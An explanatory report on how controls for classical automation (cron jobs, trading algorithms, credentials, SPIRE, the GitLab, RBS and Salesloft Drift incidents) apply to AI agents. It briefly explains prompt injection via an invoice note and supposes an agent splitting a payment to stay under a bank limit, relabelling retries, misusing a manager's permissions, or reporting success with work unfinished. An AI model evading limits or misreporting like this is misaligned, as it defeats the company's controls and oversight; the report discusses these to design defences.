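# How classical automation is controlled, and what those controls do for AI agents

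## What classical automation is and how an action is handed to a program

Classical automation is software that acts on rules, schedules or fitted models that people set before it runs. Organisations use it to pay suppliers, trade securities, refuse suspicious card payments, release software updates and run industrial plant. Nobody watches each step, so organisations put controls on these programs, which limit what a program can do or show afterwards what it did.

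An AI agent is a system that uses a language model (a statistical model that generates text) to choose and carry out its own sequence of actions toward a goal. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists security response and software deployment among the possible uses of agents in companies. Classical automation already does much of that work, under controls that engineers and regulators mostly designed for programs whose steps they knew in advance. To see which of those controls carry over to agents, one first has to know how an organisation hands an action to a program.

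### Five kinds of automation

A cron job is a command that a Unix or Linux computer runs at set times. Its owner writes the command and the time into a table, and a background program, cron, runs the command when it is due. *cron(8)*, the manual page for a Linux version (Vixie, Mašláňová and colleagues, 2013), describes how cron goes through all its tables and checks whether each job should run in the current minute.

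Trading algorithms place and manage orders on financial markets. The European Union's securities regulator, ESMA (2022), quotes the law, which defines algorithmic trading as trading in which "a computer algorithm automatically determines individual parameters of orders", including timing, price and quantity. According to ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), professional trading without algorithms is now an exception.

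Banks and card companies use fraud blocking to refuse a payment or freeze a card when a payment looks like theft. *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, by Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, describes a system based on one that their industrial partner routinely uses. The system checks the PIN and the balance, applies hand-written blocking rules, and then runs a statistical model over the payments that got through.

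A continuous integration and continuous delivery (CI/CD) pipeline takes source code from a programmer's submission to a running product. NIST's *Software Supply Chain Security in DevSecOps CI/CD Pipelines* (2024) describes the stages as building, testing, packaging and deploying. It includes non-human actors, such as the program that coordinates a build, among those that do the work.

A programmable logic controller, or PLC, is an industrial computer that reads sensors and drives valves, motors and other actuators. NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) describes how engineers load instructions into the PLC's programmable memory, and the PLC then runs a control loop with very little human involvement. Some industrial loops repeat every few milliseconds, too fast for a human operator to match.

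### The five parts of a delegated action

In all five cases, the organisation hands over the action using the same parts. A trigger starts the work, and a program holds the instructions. The program acts under an identity that the organisation has given permissions. The action changes something outside the program and leaves a record.

| Automation | Trigger | Program | Identity with permissions | Action | Record |
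|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cron job | The clock reaches a set minute | A command in a table | The user account that owns the table | Whatever the command does | Mail to the owner, or the system log |
| Trading algorithm | A market signal | Decision logic | The firm's access to the trading venue | An order | Order and trade records |
| Fraud blocking | A payment request | Rules and a fitted model | The card issuer's own system | Approve, alert or refuse | Scores and case files |
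| CI/CD pipeline | A change to the code | A scripted workflow | The pipeline's service account | A new release | Signed evidence of each build step |
| PLC | A sensor reading or a timer | Control logic in memory | The device and its connections | A valve or motor moves | A database of process data |

The identity column varies the most. A cron job runs under a named account, while a PLC's authority depends partly on its wiring, since it cannot move a valve it is not connected to. In both cases, someone has decided in advance what the program can act on.

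For example, a company's clerks enter suppliers' invoices during the day and its managers approve them. At two in the morning, cron starts a payment program (the trigger). The program selects every approved invoice that is due, writes a payment order for each, sends the orders to the bank and marks the invoices as paid. The action is the transfer of money. The program runs under a service account, which is an identity issued to a program rather than a person. This account has permission to read the invoice table, mark invoices as paid and submit payments from a single bank account. The program also keeps a record of each payment, listing the time, service account, invoice number, amount, payee and bank's response.

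The company can place a control on each of these parts. It can restrict who may change the schedule that triggers the program; cron by default requires that only a table's owner can write to it. It can also require a second developer to review every change to the program's code before the change goes in, as NIST recommends for software generally. PLCs have a physical counterpart to code review, a key switch that NIST advises operators to leave in the "Run" position except while somebody is programming the device.

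The service account is a third place to apply controls. Under least privilege, the rule that an identity holds only the permissions its task needs, the payment program's account would have no right to approve an invoice or add a supplier. The company would also give those two rights to different people, which is called segregation of duties. To limit the action itself, the bank can refuse any single payment above, say, €20,000, or any payment to an account that is not on an agreed list. The company can also keep the log where the payment program can add lines but not change existing ones, and have a clerk compare it with the approved invoices each morning.

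### What a control does, and when

Auditors sort controls by timing. A preventive control stops an action before it takes effect, as the bank's €20,000 limit does. A detective control reveals an action after it has taken effect, as the clerk's morning comparison does. A corrective control limits or reverses the damage once somebody has found it, for instance by recalling the transfer and repairing the program. NIST lists its security objectives for industrial plants in much the same order: restrict access and modification, detect events and incidents, and restore the system afterwards.

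The same measure can fall under two of these headings, depending on the action. In the system of Dal Pozzolo and colleagues, the issuer blocks a card as soon as investigators confirm a fraud. The block comes too late to stop the purchase that revealed the fraud, but it prevents the next one.

How far an organisation can rely on detection depends on whether it can undo the action. A team can often replace a faulty software release with the previous version. But a wrong transfer sent at two in the morning may be impossible to recall by the time the clerk arrives, and a valve that opens at the wrong moment may cause an explosion before anyone detects the error. The drawback of preventive controls is that they also stop legitimate actions. For example, the payment program will hold up a genuine invoice for €25,000 until a person deals with it.

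Authentication establishes which identity is making a request by checking a credential such as a password, key or certificate. Authorization determines what that identity may do. NIST puts them in this order for pipelines, with the system verifying credentials before it assigns permissions according to the organisation's policies. Accountability is the ability to trace an action to the identity that performed it and to the people who answer for that identity. In the example, the bank authenticates the service account by its certificate and authorizes the payment because the service account has the right to pay from that bank account. An auditor can then use the log to trace the payment to the invoice, and from there to the manager who approved it.

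These controls don't check whether the payment is correct. If a programming error doubles every amount, the bank will still recognise the service account and find each payment within its permissions, and the log will accurately record the wrong amounts. Authentication and authorization were enough for payment programs because other controls, chiefly review and testing, had already addressed what the program would do.

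### Where an AI agent differs

A trading algorithm acts alone, but somebody determined beforehand how it would act. The British version of the trading rules, which appears in Better Regulation's *Article 18 Algorithmic trading*, covers automated systems that make decisions "according to pre-determined parameters". This is more helpful for distinguishing classical automation from AI agents than the level of supervision. Booth and colleagues define software and AI agents as systems capable of autonomous decisions and of action "with limited human supervision to achieve complex goals", but a PLC also works with hardly any human involvement, and the EU's definition of algorithmic trading includes the words "limited or no human intervention".

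Nobody has done so in the same sense with an agent. Suppose the company replaces its payment program with an agent and tells it to pay the invoices that are due. The trigger, the service account and the bank can all stay as they were, but three things change.

First, the agent chooses its steps at run time, whereas the old program always read the same table and wrote the same kind of order. The agent may read the table, notice that an invoice lacks an account number, search the company's email for it, open an attachment and only then prepare the payment. In the general pattern that Booth and colleagues describe, the system takes in instructions, fetches further context based on them, processes the results and may then act, and it can repeat this loop several times. A reviewer can read the agent's instructions and its list of tools, but the sequence of steps does not exist until the agent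 runs. NIST therefore asked for public comment, in the same paper, on how to establish least privilege for an agent when its required actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed".

Second, the agent's input may contain instructions. If a supplier writes "our bank details have changed, please use the account below" in the notes on an invoice, the old program at most copies the sentence from one field to another. An agent may act on it, as a tired clerk might. Security specialists call it prompt injection when someone plants text that a language model then follows as an instruction. The injection is direct if the attacker types the text to the model, and indirect if the text is in a document or web page that the agent fetches.

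Classical programs can have a related fault, in which an attacker types database commands into a form and the program executes them. Programmers can reliably prevent this by passing the command and the data to the database separately. A language model receives commands and data as one run of text. Developers can train it to give more weight to some passages than to others, which lowers the risk but does not separate commands from data in the way that a database allows.

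The third difference is that the same input may lead to different actions. A language model computes probabilities for the next piece of text, and the software around it usually picks that piece at random according to those probabilities, so two runs that start identically can diverge early and produce different results. A classical program can also behave differently between runs if the clock or the database has changed, but a tester who reproduces those conditions will normally reproduce the behaviour.

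This changes what a test can show. Suppose an agent mishandles one invoice in a thousand, at random. A trial on 100 invoices will show no fault about 90% of the time (0.999 to the power of 100). But at 200 invoices a night, the company should expect at least one mishandled invoice on about 18% of nights. A hundred correct results from the old program meant that it would handle those same invoices correctly again, but from the agent they are only a fairly small sample for estimating its failure rate.

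Fraud blocking already mixed fixed rules with statistical judgement before AI agents arrived. *ARMS* (2020) describes a system in which a model trained on past transactions takes the features *x* of a new one, such as its amount, and computes a score *ŷ* between 0 and 1, typically the probability of fraud given those features. A set of rules, in effect a function *f*(*x*, *ŷ*), then turns the features and the score into an action: accept, alert or decline. One rule might accept any transaction with a score below 0.5, and another might decline large amounts. People write these rules, but Dal Pozzolo and colleagues report that investigators can neither interpret the model nor edit it by hand, and that the operator usually retrains it at the end of each day.

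The system is still classical automation, even though nightly retraining changes part of the program in ways that no one has spelled out. Between retrainings the model is fixed, so identical features produce an identical score, and whatever the score, the system can only pick from a short list of actions that people drew up. An agent with access to e-mail, a ledger and a payment interface can combine its tools in sequences that nobody listed.

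We therefore need to ask whether each control on classical automation depends on the program staying the same. Trading rules include both kinds of control. Firms must retest an algorithm after each material change, and ESMA suggests that they consider retesting when they retrain a machine-learning component. It also warns that many small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. Retesting depends on the program's behaviour staying the same between tests. Firms must also install hard blocks, which stop an individual order if its price or size is outside limits that a trader cannot override. Because a hard block acts on the order, it works the same way whether a simple rule, a fitted model or an agent produced the order.

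Some controls that seem independent of the program partly depend on how it behaves. The bank's limit of €20,000 per payment applies to any sender, but the company chose a limit per payment because it knew that its program sends exactly one payment for each invoice. If an invoice is for €50,000, the old program fails and the invoice waits for a person. An agent with the goal of getting invoices paid might send three smaller payments, each within the limit. A ceiling on the night's total, or on the total for each invoice, would prevent this, but the company had no reason to ask for one with the old program.

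## Scheduled jobs

The payment program from the example starts at two in the morning because of one line in a table, known as a crontab. The line might read:

`0 2 * * * /opt/payments/pay-invoices`

The first five fields give the minute, the hour, the day of the month, the month and the day of the week, and the rest of the line is the command. An asterisk stands for every value, so this command runs at 02:00 every day.

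Once a minute the cron daemon (the background program) compares the time with each line and starts every command whose fields match. *crontab(5)* (Vixie, 2012), the manual page for the format, explains that if a line restricts both the day of the month and the day of the week, cron runs the command when either one matches. Suppose the company wants to pay suppliers on the first of the month, but only if that is a weekday, and an administrator writes `0 2 1 * 1-5`. The payment job will run every weekday, and also on the first when it falls on a weekend. A syntax check won't catch this mistake, because the line is valid.

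Cron runs a command under the account that owns the crontab, so the job has all of that account's permissions, including any it does not need and any added later. If the administrator puts the payment command in her own crontab, it runs every night with her right to add suppliers, and nobody is watching to question an odd result. Organisations avoid some of these unneeded permissions by giving a job its own service account.

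Taking the rights away can also cause trouble. According to the manual on man.bsd.lv, FreeBSD's cron skips a user's jobs if the account is locked or expired. If the company locks the administrator's account when she leaves, her jobs stop, and these may include a nightly backup that everyone had forgotten ran under her account.

### Jobs that fail unseen

A Unix program returns an exit code when it ends, which is zero for success and any other number for failure. Cron does little with this code. On Debian, a widely used version of Linux, cron logs only the start of each job by default, and an administrator has to change a setting to log failures (*cron(8)*). Cron does mail a job's output to its owner, but a job that fails without printing anything produces no mail. Many owners also redirect the output to a file, so cron has nothing to mail. The usual control is a small script that runs the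 job, reads its exit code, and alerts someone if the code is not zero.

This control works only if the alert arrives. On 31 January 2017, an engineer at GitLab, a company that hosts software projects, meant to empty the database directory on a standby server but emptied the main server's instead. The engineer stopped within a second or two, but about 300 GB had already been deleted. GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) reports that staff then looked for the daily backups and found the storage empty.

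The backup job had been failing because it used version 9.2 of the backup tool on a version 9.6 database. GitLab's software package chose the tool's version based on the database files on the same machine. The job ran on a different machine without these files, so the package defaulted to 9.2. Each time the tool failed, cron e-mailed the error, but the receiving mail server rejected the e-mails because they lacked the sender authentication that GitLab's domain required.

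GitLab had not enabled disk snapshots for its database servers because it assumed its other backups were enough. It had not tested its backups regularly because nobody was responsible for them. GitLab recovered most of the data from a copy an engineer had happened to make for a test about six hours earlier. The site was down for about 18 hours, and GitLab estimated that it had lost at least 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and roughly 700 user accounts.

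An alert for a missing success signal would probably have revealed the problem much earlier. The job sends a signal to a monitoring service when it finishes successfully, and the service alerts someone if no signal has arrived by a set time, such as 03:00. The alert is sent if the job fails, but also if cron has stopped, the machine is off, or somebody has deleted the job's line from the crontab. The monitoring service has to run elsewhere, or the same fault may stop both the job and the alert.

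A success signal is only the job's own report, so it is safer to check the job's effect, for example whether the newest backup file is less than a day old and about the expected size. After the outage, GitLab began to monitor its backups and planned automated restore tests, which are the only real proof that a backup is usable.

### Overlapping runs

Cron also starts a job without checking whether its last run has finished. Davidovič's *Distributed Periodic Scheduling with Cron*, which describes the scheduling service Google built for its own teams, calls ordinary cron launches "fire-and-forget". If an hourly job takes 70 minutes one night, cron starts the next run while the first is still working. Two copies of the payment program could then read the same list of unpaid invoices and both pay them.

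A lock prevents runs of the same job from overlapping. Before doing anything else, the program requests an exclusive lock on a particular file from the operating system. The system grants the lock to one process at a time, so a second run cannot get it and exits. If the first run crashes, the system releases the lock. But if the first run hangs, it keeps the lock and every later run exits immediately, so engineers add a run-time limit that ends the job after, say, 50 minutes.

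A file lock on one machine doesn't stop a copy of the job from running on another. Some versions of cron can share one set of tables among several machines, and *cron(8)* describes a setting that names the only machine allowed to run the jobs. If that machine fails, the jobs stop until somebody names another. *Launch a task periodically*, from the documentation for the task queue Procrastinate, describes how a database can avoid this problem. Any number of workers can try to queue a job, and the database ensures that only one succeeds in each period.

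### Running a job twice

In central Europe, the clocks go forward from 02:00 to 03:00 one night in March and back from 03:00 to 02:00 one night in October. The payment program's starting time is therefore missing on one night of the year and comes twice on another. According to *crontab(5)*, cron skips a job in the missing hour and runs a job in the repeated hour twice. But *cron(8)*, from the same software project, describes cron as running the skipped job immediately and the repeated job only once. A careful owner would test the installed version or move the job out of that hour.

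Restarts are harder to plan for. Suppose the computer crashes at 02:10, after the program has sent about 120 of 200 payment orders, and a clerk restarts it at 08:00. The program marks an invoice as paid only after sending the order. If the crash came between these two steps, the bank has the order but the invoice is not marked as paid, so the second run will pay it again.

The remedy is to make the operation idempotent, which means that doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. "Set the balance to €100" is idempotent and "subtract €10 from the balance" is not. A payment is naturally of the second kind, but a unique transaction key can make it safe to repeat:

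1. The program builds a key from the supplier's number and the invoice number, such as `S204-INV4711`.
2. It saves the key in its own database with the status "pending".
3. It sends the payment order to the bank, together with the key.
4. The bank looks up the key. If the key is new, the bank makes the payment and stores the key with the result. If the key is already there, the bank returns the stored result and moves no money.
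5. The program marks the invoice as paid.

If the program crashes after step 2, the next run finds the pending entry and sends the order, and the bank makes the payment. If it crashes after step 4, the next run resends the same order, and the bank returns the first result. The supplier is paid once in both cases. The bank has to save the payment and the key together, because a crash between saving one and the other could cause a missed or repeated payment.

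The choice of key matters as much as the check. If the program included the run date in the key, an invoice left over from Monday would have a new key on Tuesday, and the bank would pay it twice. If the key were made from only the supplier and the amount, a second genuine invoice from that supplier for the same amount would never get paid.

### Google's choice between skipping and repeating

Some jobs are difficult to make idempotent. Davidovič's example is a program that sends a newsletter to a long mailing list. If the scheduler loses track of whether it started such a job, it must risk either skipping the run or repeating it. Google generally prefers to skip, because the owner can still start a skipped job but may be unable to recall a second newsletter.

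This preference makes sense only if the owner finds out about a skipped run. Davidovič notes that a monthly payroll run must not be skipped, and he tells owners to monitor their jobs, for instance by independently checking their effects. Without that check, Google's rule would replace a visible mistake (two newsletters) with one that might go unnoticed for weeks.

Google also tries to make the choice rare. It runs several copies of the cron service, three by default, and one of them, the leader, starts the jobs. Before each launch, the leader sends the other copies a report naming the job and its scheduled time, and waits for a majority to confirm it. It sends a second report when the launch is complete. If the leader fails between the two reports, the others elect a new one, normally in less than a minute.

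The new leader knows that a launch began but not whether it succeeded. According to Davidovič, either the launch must be safe to repeat or the new leader must be able to look up what happened. Google makes the lookup possible by fixing each job's name in advance. The new leader searches the data centre for that name and starts the job only if the search finds nothing.

The name has to include the scheduled time. Otherwise, a new leader that found a finished job could not tell whether it was the run in question or an earlier one, and might start the run again. Both the job name and the payment key have to identify what should happen only once, which for Google is each scheduled run. The payment key had to leave out the date because the company wants each invoice paid once, however many nights that takes.

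### Stale input and the RBS failure of 2012

A job that starts at a fixed time relies on earlier jobs having finished. If the program that imports approved invoices usually finishes at 01:30 but is late one night, the payment program will process yesterday's list or half of today's and still return an exit code of zero, which signals success. To prevent this, the import can finish by writing a file with the date, the number of invoices and their total. The payment program checks these figures against its input before it sends any payments.

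Banks have too many overnight jobs for such pairwise arrangements, so they use a batch scheduler, which queues the jobs and runs them in the right order. In 2012 the Royal Bank of Scotland group had one scheduler for RBS's own accounts and another shared by its subsidiaries NatWest and Ulster Bank. The *Final Notice* (2014) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) describes what happened to the shared scheduler.

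On Sunday 17 June, the group's technology staff upgraded the shared scheduler from Version 1 to Version 2A. On Monday night the mainframe slowed down and several batches failed, but specialists re-ran them by hand and completed the night's work. On Tuesday the staff went back to Version 1. They had tested going back from Version 2, but not from Version 2A, which contained an extra patch and proved incompatible with Version 1. Many jobs then failed to appear in the queues.

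Staff reloaded the missing jobs manually. They had largely finished NatWest's batch by Wednesday morning, but Ulster Bank's fell behind, and by Thursday it was more than a day late. The next day's processing began before the current day's was complete, and the two sets of files interfered with each other. Holding back the new batch until the old one was done would have avoided this bank-wide case of the overlap problem, but it would have delayed the newer payments further.

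Cash machines mostly kept working, but they showed old balances because transactions were missing or duplicated. The systems that approve card purchases also used the wrong balances, so some customers could not pay in shops. RBS had a separate scheduler but was also affected because it needed data from the other two banks. Most RBS and NatWest systems recovered by 26 June and most Ulster Bank systems by 10 July. The failure affected at least 6.5 million customers in the UK, about a tenth of the population.

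The FCA fined the banks £42 million. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the soundness of banks, fined them another £14 million, its first fine. Both fines included a 30% discount for early settlement. The PRA (2014) warned that the failure could have harmed the stability of the financial system in an extreme case. The Central Bank of Ireland fined Ulster Bank's Irish company €3.5 million after about 600,000 customers went without basic services over 28 days.

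The FCA attributed the incident to the group's poor preparation for a scheduler failure. Detection was not the main weakness, since staff had noticed the trouble on the first night. Staff had tested going back to the old version, but not with realistic volumes of data, and one scheduler served two banks and managed too many jobs. The group's continuity policy covered the loss of a whole data centre but gave too little attention to software faults, which are more likely. The group spent over £1 billion a year maintaining its systems, so lack of money was not the cause.

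Two years earlier, in August 2010, the group's own auditors had finished an audit of batch processing that covered the procedure for returning to an old version. They could not fully test the controls because staff had not documented earlier returns, and they left this out of their final report. In July 2012 the group's board recorded that "with hindsight, batch processing was taken for granted". By March 2014, according to RBS (2014), the group had four separate schedulers, which made one failure much less likely to affect several banks.

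### AI agents on a schedule

If the company has cron start an AI agent at 02:00 instead of the payment program, the lock still works, because the operating system grants it to one process at a time, whatever that process does next. A 50-minute run-time limit will also stop the agent, but it may leave the work half done at a point nobody planned for.

The transaction key also works for AI agents, provided that the agent does not write it. The payment tool should build the key from the invoice record, because if an agent labels its second attempt `INV4711-retry`, that creates a new key and the bank will pay again. If an agent splits a €50,000 invoice into three payments, all three would have the same key, so the bank would pay only the first. This would leave the invoice partly paid but keep the total within the limit.

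Repeating a run is also riskier with an agent because its output may differ each time. The old program prepares the same orders from the same invoices, so the bank can recognise each repeat. An agent may word a message to a supplier differently on its second run, and a mail system that looks for identical messages will send both. The key therefore has to identify the task, such as "reminder for invoice 4711", and the mail tool has to refuse a second message for that task.

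Exit codes lose most of their value when the job is run by an agent. An exit code of zero from the payment program means that the program reached the end of a sequence that people had reviewed and tested. With an agent, it may mean only that the software around the model stopped without an error. The agent might have paid 180 of 200 invoices and concluded that it was finished. An alarm that waits for the agent's own success signal could miss this too, because the agent could send the signal with invoices still unpaid.

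Davidovič's advice to check a job's effect independently is more useful here. At six in the morning, a separate program can count the due invoices that are still unpaid and compare the bank's list of payments with the approved amounts. This check works regardless of how the agent did the job, but somebody has to be able to say beforehand what the correct result is. That is easy for invoices and much harder if the agent's nightly task is to answer customers' complaints.

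## Service identities and credentials

When cron starts the payment program at two in the morning, the operating system records which account the program runs under. The bank doesn't have that record and receives only a network connection. The program therefore has to prove its identity with a credential, without anyone there to type one in.

### From user IDs to short-lived tokens

On a Unix computer, the kernel (the core of the operating system) attaches a number called a user ID to every program it starts. The payment account's user ID might be 1042. When a program opens a file, the kernel checks the program's user ID against the file's permissions, so the program doesn't have to present a secret that a thief could copy.

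User IDs work less well between machines. NFS, a common system for sharing files among Unix computers, originally accepted whatever user ID the other computer sent. Anyone who controlled one computer on the network could claim to be user 1042.

Programs have long used a service account with a password to log in to a database on another machine. The password sits in a configuration file so that the program can read it without a person's help, but anyone who can read the file or a backup of it can log in too. Changing a stolen password locks out the thief, but also every program that still has the old one. Administrators who don't know which programs use the password tend to put off changing it.

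Kerberos, a login system from the 1980s, verifies an account without sending its password or secret key over the network. A central server holds a copy of each account's key, and an automated program stores its own copy in a file called a keytab. The program uses this key to get tickets, usually valid for several hours, which it presents to other services. Anyone who copies the keytab can request tickets in the program's name.

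An API key is a long random string that a web service issues to a customer, whose program then sends it with every request. It takes a minute to set up, but NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August 2026, points out that an API key doesn't prove identity, since anyone who has it can use it. A key also tends to give access to the whole service, not just the part the program needs.

The payment program identifies itself to the bank with a client certificate. The company generates a private key and a matching public key, and a certificate authority signs the certificate, which links the public key to the program's name. Each time the program connects, it signs fresh data with the private key, and the bank checks the signature with the public key. The private key never crosses the network, and a security chip can hold it so that even an administrator cannot copy it.

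Programs in a cloud data centre often don't need a stored secret. The cloud platform starts each program, so it can issue a signed token that names the program, the service the token is for, and the time it expires. Most of these tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who presents them. NIST recommends tying tokens to a private key where possible, so that a copied token is useless without the key.

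| Credential | What is stored | What a thief gains | How to revoke it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unix user ID | A number, no secret | The account's rights on one machine, while the thief controls a program there | Stop the account's programs and lock it |
| Service account password | The password, in a form the program can read | A login from any machine the server accepts | Change it on the server and in every program |
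| Kerberos keytab | A secret key | New tickets in the account's name | Change the key and let old tickets expire |
| API key | A random string | Everything the key opens, often from anywhere | Delete it at the provider |
| Client certificate | A private key and the certificate | Connections in the program's name until the certificate expires | Add it to a revocation list, which every server must check |
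| Short-lived token | Nothing lasting | Access until the token expires | Stop issuing new ones and wait |

### How SPIRE identifies a program

Many companies move their passwords and keys into an encrypted vault. This helps, but a program needs a credential to open the vault, and the company has to store that credential somewhere else.

SPIFFE, an open standard for program identities, avoids the problem by identifying a program from its surroundings. Each program gets a name, the SPIFFE ID. In an example from the documentation of Istio, which manages traffic between services, the name combines the organisation's domain with the program's group and service account. SPIRE is software that issues certificates for these names. It has a central server and a helper on each machine, which the documentation calls an agent although it involves no AI. SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* describes the process,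 which for the payment program would go as follows:

1. An administrator registers the program with the server. The entry gives its SPIFFE ID and the properties that a program must have to receive it, such as user ID 1042 and a particular file path.
2. The helper starts and proves which machine it is on. In Amazon's cloud, it sends the server an identity document that Amazon has issued for that machine, and the server checks the document with Amazon.
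3. The server issues the helper a certificate of its own and sends it the entries for programs that may run on that machine.
4. The helper requests a certificate for each of these programs. The server signs the certificates, and the helper keeps them ready.
5. The payment program starts and asks the helper for its identity over a local connection, without presenting any password or key.
6. The helper asks the kernel which process is calling, and looks up that process's user ID and file path.
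7. The helper compares these properties with the entries and hands over the matching certificate.

SPIRE therefore still uses the old user ID, but turns it into a certificate that other machines can check. Where no cloud platform can identify the machine, an administrator can give the helper a single-use token, or the helper can use a key in a security chip.

The result is only as reliable as the registered properties. If the entry lists only user ID 1042, any program an attacker runs under that account will receive the payment program's certificate. Adding the file path makes this harder, but an attacker with full control of the machine can get around both checks.

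### Workload identity federation

A company can't install a SPIRE helper on a machine that belongs to somebody else, and many companies rent their CI/CD pipelines. Suppose such a pipeline has to upload each new version of the payment program to the company's cloud account. For years, the usual method was to create a long-lived cloud key and paste it into the pipeline's settings. With workload identity federation, the pipeline exchanges a signed statement about itself for a temporary credential:

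1. An administrator tells the cloud provider which pipeline service's statements to accept, and on what conditions. The conditions might name the payment program's code repository and its main branch.
2. When a job starts, the pipeline service writes a statement that gives the job's repository and branch, the intended recipient, and an expiry time a few minutes away. It signs the statement with its private key.
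3. The job sends the statement to the cloud provider's token service.
4. The token service checks the signature against the pipeline service's public key, then checks the recipient and the expiry time, and compares the repository and branch with the administrator's conditions.
5. If everything matches, the token service returns a temporary credential, often valid for an hour.

The company no longer has a cloud key in the pipeline's settings that someone could steal. But a pipeline service normally signs statements for all its customers with the same keys. If the administrator leaves the repository out of the conditions in step 1, a stranger with an account at the same service can get a genuine statement and exchange it for access to the company's cloud.

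### A one-year key and a 15-minute token

If a thief copies a credential at a random moment in its lifetime, a one-year key stays valid for another six months on average, and a 15-minute token for another seven and a half minutes.

The comparison assumes that nobody notices the theft. A stolen credential works until it expires or somebody revokes it. If the company discovers the theft and deletes the key after ten days, the key is usable for ten days instead of six months, but that is still 960 times the full life of the token. The token expires on its own, even if the company never discovers the theft.

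A short lifetime helps most with forgotten copies of a credential. According to NIST, people often leave keys and tokens unprotected in configuration files and logs. A one-year key found in last month's log would still work, but a 15-minute token would have expired. A short lifetime helps much less against an attacker who still controls the machine, because the attacker can request new tokens the same way the program does. An attacker can also send a fraudulent payment before a 15-minute token expires.

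Short-lived tokens make automation less reliable. A payment run that takes 40 minutes has to renew its token at least twice, and if the token service is down for longer than a token's remaining life, the run stops partway through. The company lowers its risk of theft but now depends on the token service always being available. This seems a good trade-off for anything that handles money, provided the program can safely resume an interrupted run, as the transaction keys in the payment example allow.

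### The theft of the Salesloft Drift tokens

In August 2025 an attacker used tokens stolen from one supplier, Salesloft, to copy data from many companies. Salesloft sells an AI chat agent called Drift, which its customers had connected to their accounts at Salesforce, whose software holds sales and customer-service records.

The connections used OAuth, a standard that lets an account holder give an application limited access without sharing a password. The application receives an access token, which provides that access and typically expires soon. It often also receives a refresh token, which it can use to get new access tokens for much longer. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the attacker had stolen both. When a thief has both, the short life of access tokens gives little protection because the thief can get new ones.

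*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) is Google's account of the investigation. From 8 August or earlier until at least 18 August, the attacker used the tokens to query customers' Salesforce accounts and export large amounts of data. The queries covered support cases, customer accounts, users and sales opportunities. The attacker then searched the exported data for passwords, Amazon cloud keys and access tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. Larsen and colleagues believe the attacker mainly wanted these credentials.

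Google's investigators told The Hacker News that they knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. That figure covers exposed organisations, whether or not theft was confirmed.

On 20 August Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens, and Salesforce removed Drift from its app marketplace. This stopped the attacker's Salesforce queries for every customer at once, at least 12 days after they began. It did not disable the passwords and cloud keys in the data the attacker already had. Larsen and colleagues told each organisation to search its own records for such secrets and replace them.

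On 28 August Google announced that the attacker had also stolen tokens for Drift's e-mail connection and used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. The attacker could reach only accounts that their owners had connected to Drift, not others in the same organisation. Google revoked these tokens, switched off the connection, and advised Drift's customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially stolen. Salesforce later disabled all its connections with Salesloft's products, according to the security company Field Effect.

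Google's account does not mention any misbehaviour by the AI in Drift. A chat program with fixed answers would have exposed the same records if it had held the same tokens. The case still matters for agents because an agent is more useful the more accounts it can reach, and a supplier that runs agents for many customers will hold many tokens in one place.

### Owners, rotation and removal

A cloud key pasted into a support case years earlier was useful to the Drift attacker only if it still worked, which depended on how the company managed its credentials.

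Companies are fairly good at closing people's accounts because HR reports when someone leaves. Nobody sends such a notice when a program is no longer used, so its service account and key remain, and after a few years no one dares to delete them in case something breaks.

Each service identity needs a named owner who periodically confirms that the program still needs it. When the owner changes jobs, the company transfers the identity to someone else before closing the owner's account. The company also needs an inventory that lists every identity with its owner, its credentials, the programs that use them and the date of last use. The date of last use is the most helpful entry for finding abandoned identities, but a program that runs once a year, such as one that prepares the annual financial statements, may still need an identity that has been idle for eleven months.

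Rotation, the regular replacement of a credential, causes failures when the old credential stops working before every program has the new one. A safe procedure keeps both valid during the change. An administrator creates a second key, installs it in the programs and watches the service's log until the old key no longer appears. She then disables the old key, which she can re-enable if a forgotten program fails, and deletes it after a few weeks.

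A credential with an expiry date stops working unless someone renews it, even if the company has lost its inventory of credentials. But a certificate can also expire while the payment program still needs it, so the company needs a warning some weeks ahead, sent to a team rather than to one person's mailbox.

AI agents make this work harder because people can create them quickly. Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents* reports that the Kantara Initiative, a digital identity organisation, planned to extend its list of identity risks to agents, then decided that they needed a separate one. An agent may exist for seconds or indefinitely, and its owner can copy it at will. Kantara's list includes identities that remain after their agents are gone and dormant credentials that someone can exploit. A yearly review of accounts is adequate for a payment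 program but would miss most agents. It makes more sense for the system that starts an agent to create its identity and remove that identity when the agent stops.

### An agent's own identity or a borrowed one

Giving an AI agent the finance manager's login is the quickest way to let it take over payments. According to NIST, people now commonly give agents their personal and company credentials, or run agents on their own computers under their own accounts.

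When an agent uses a manager's credentials, the bank and the ledger can't distinguish its actions from hers. If the agent misbehaves, the company can stop it only by locking her out too. The agent also has all her permissions. A payment job run from an administrator's own crontab had the same fault, but it used only the permissions its code called for. An agent that can't complete a payment may try another way, such as using the manager's permission to change a supplier's bank details.

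A shared service account separates the agent from the manager, but not from other agents. If ten agents use one account and one of them pays the wrong supplier, the bank's log records only the account. The account also needs every permission that any of the ten requires, and revoking its credential stops them all.

Giving an agent its own identity lets a company set the agent's permissions separately, identify its actions in the log, and stop it without stopping other programs. The ability to stop one program separately may matter more for agents than for earlier programs. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants in a NIST workshop in May said isolating one machine may not contain a compromised agent, because it can still act through connected services. Revoking the agent's credentials works wherever it is running, although bearer tokens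 already issued may remain valid until they expire.

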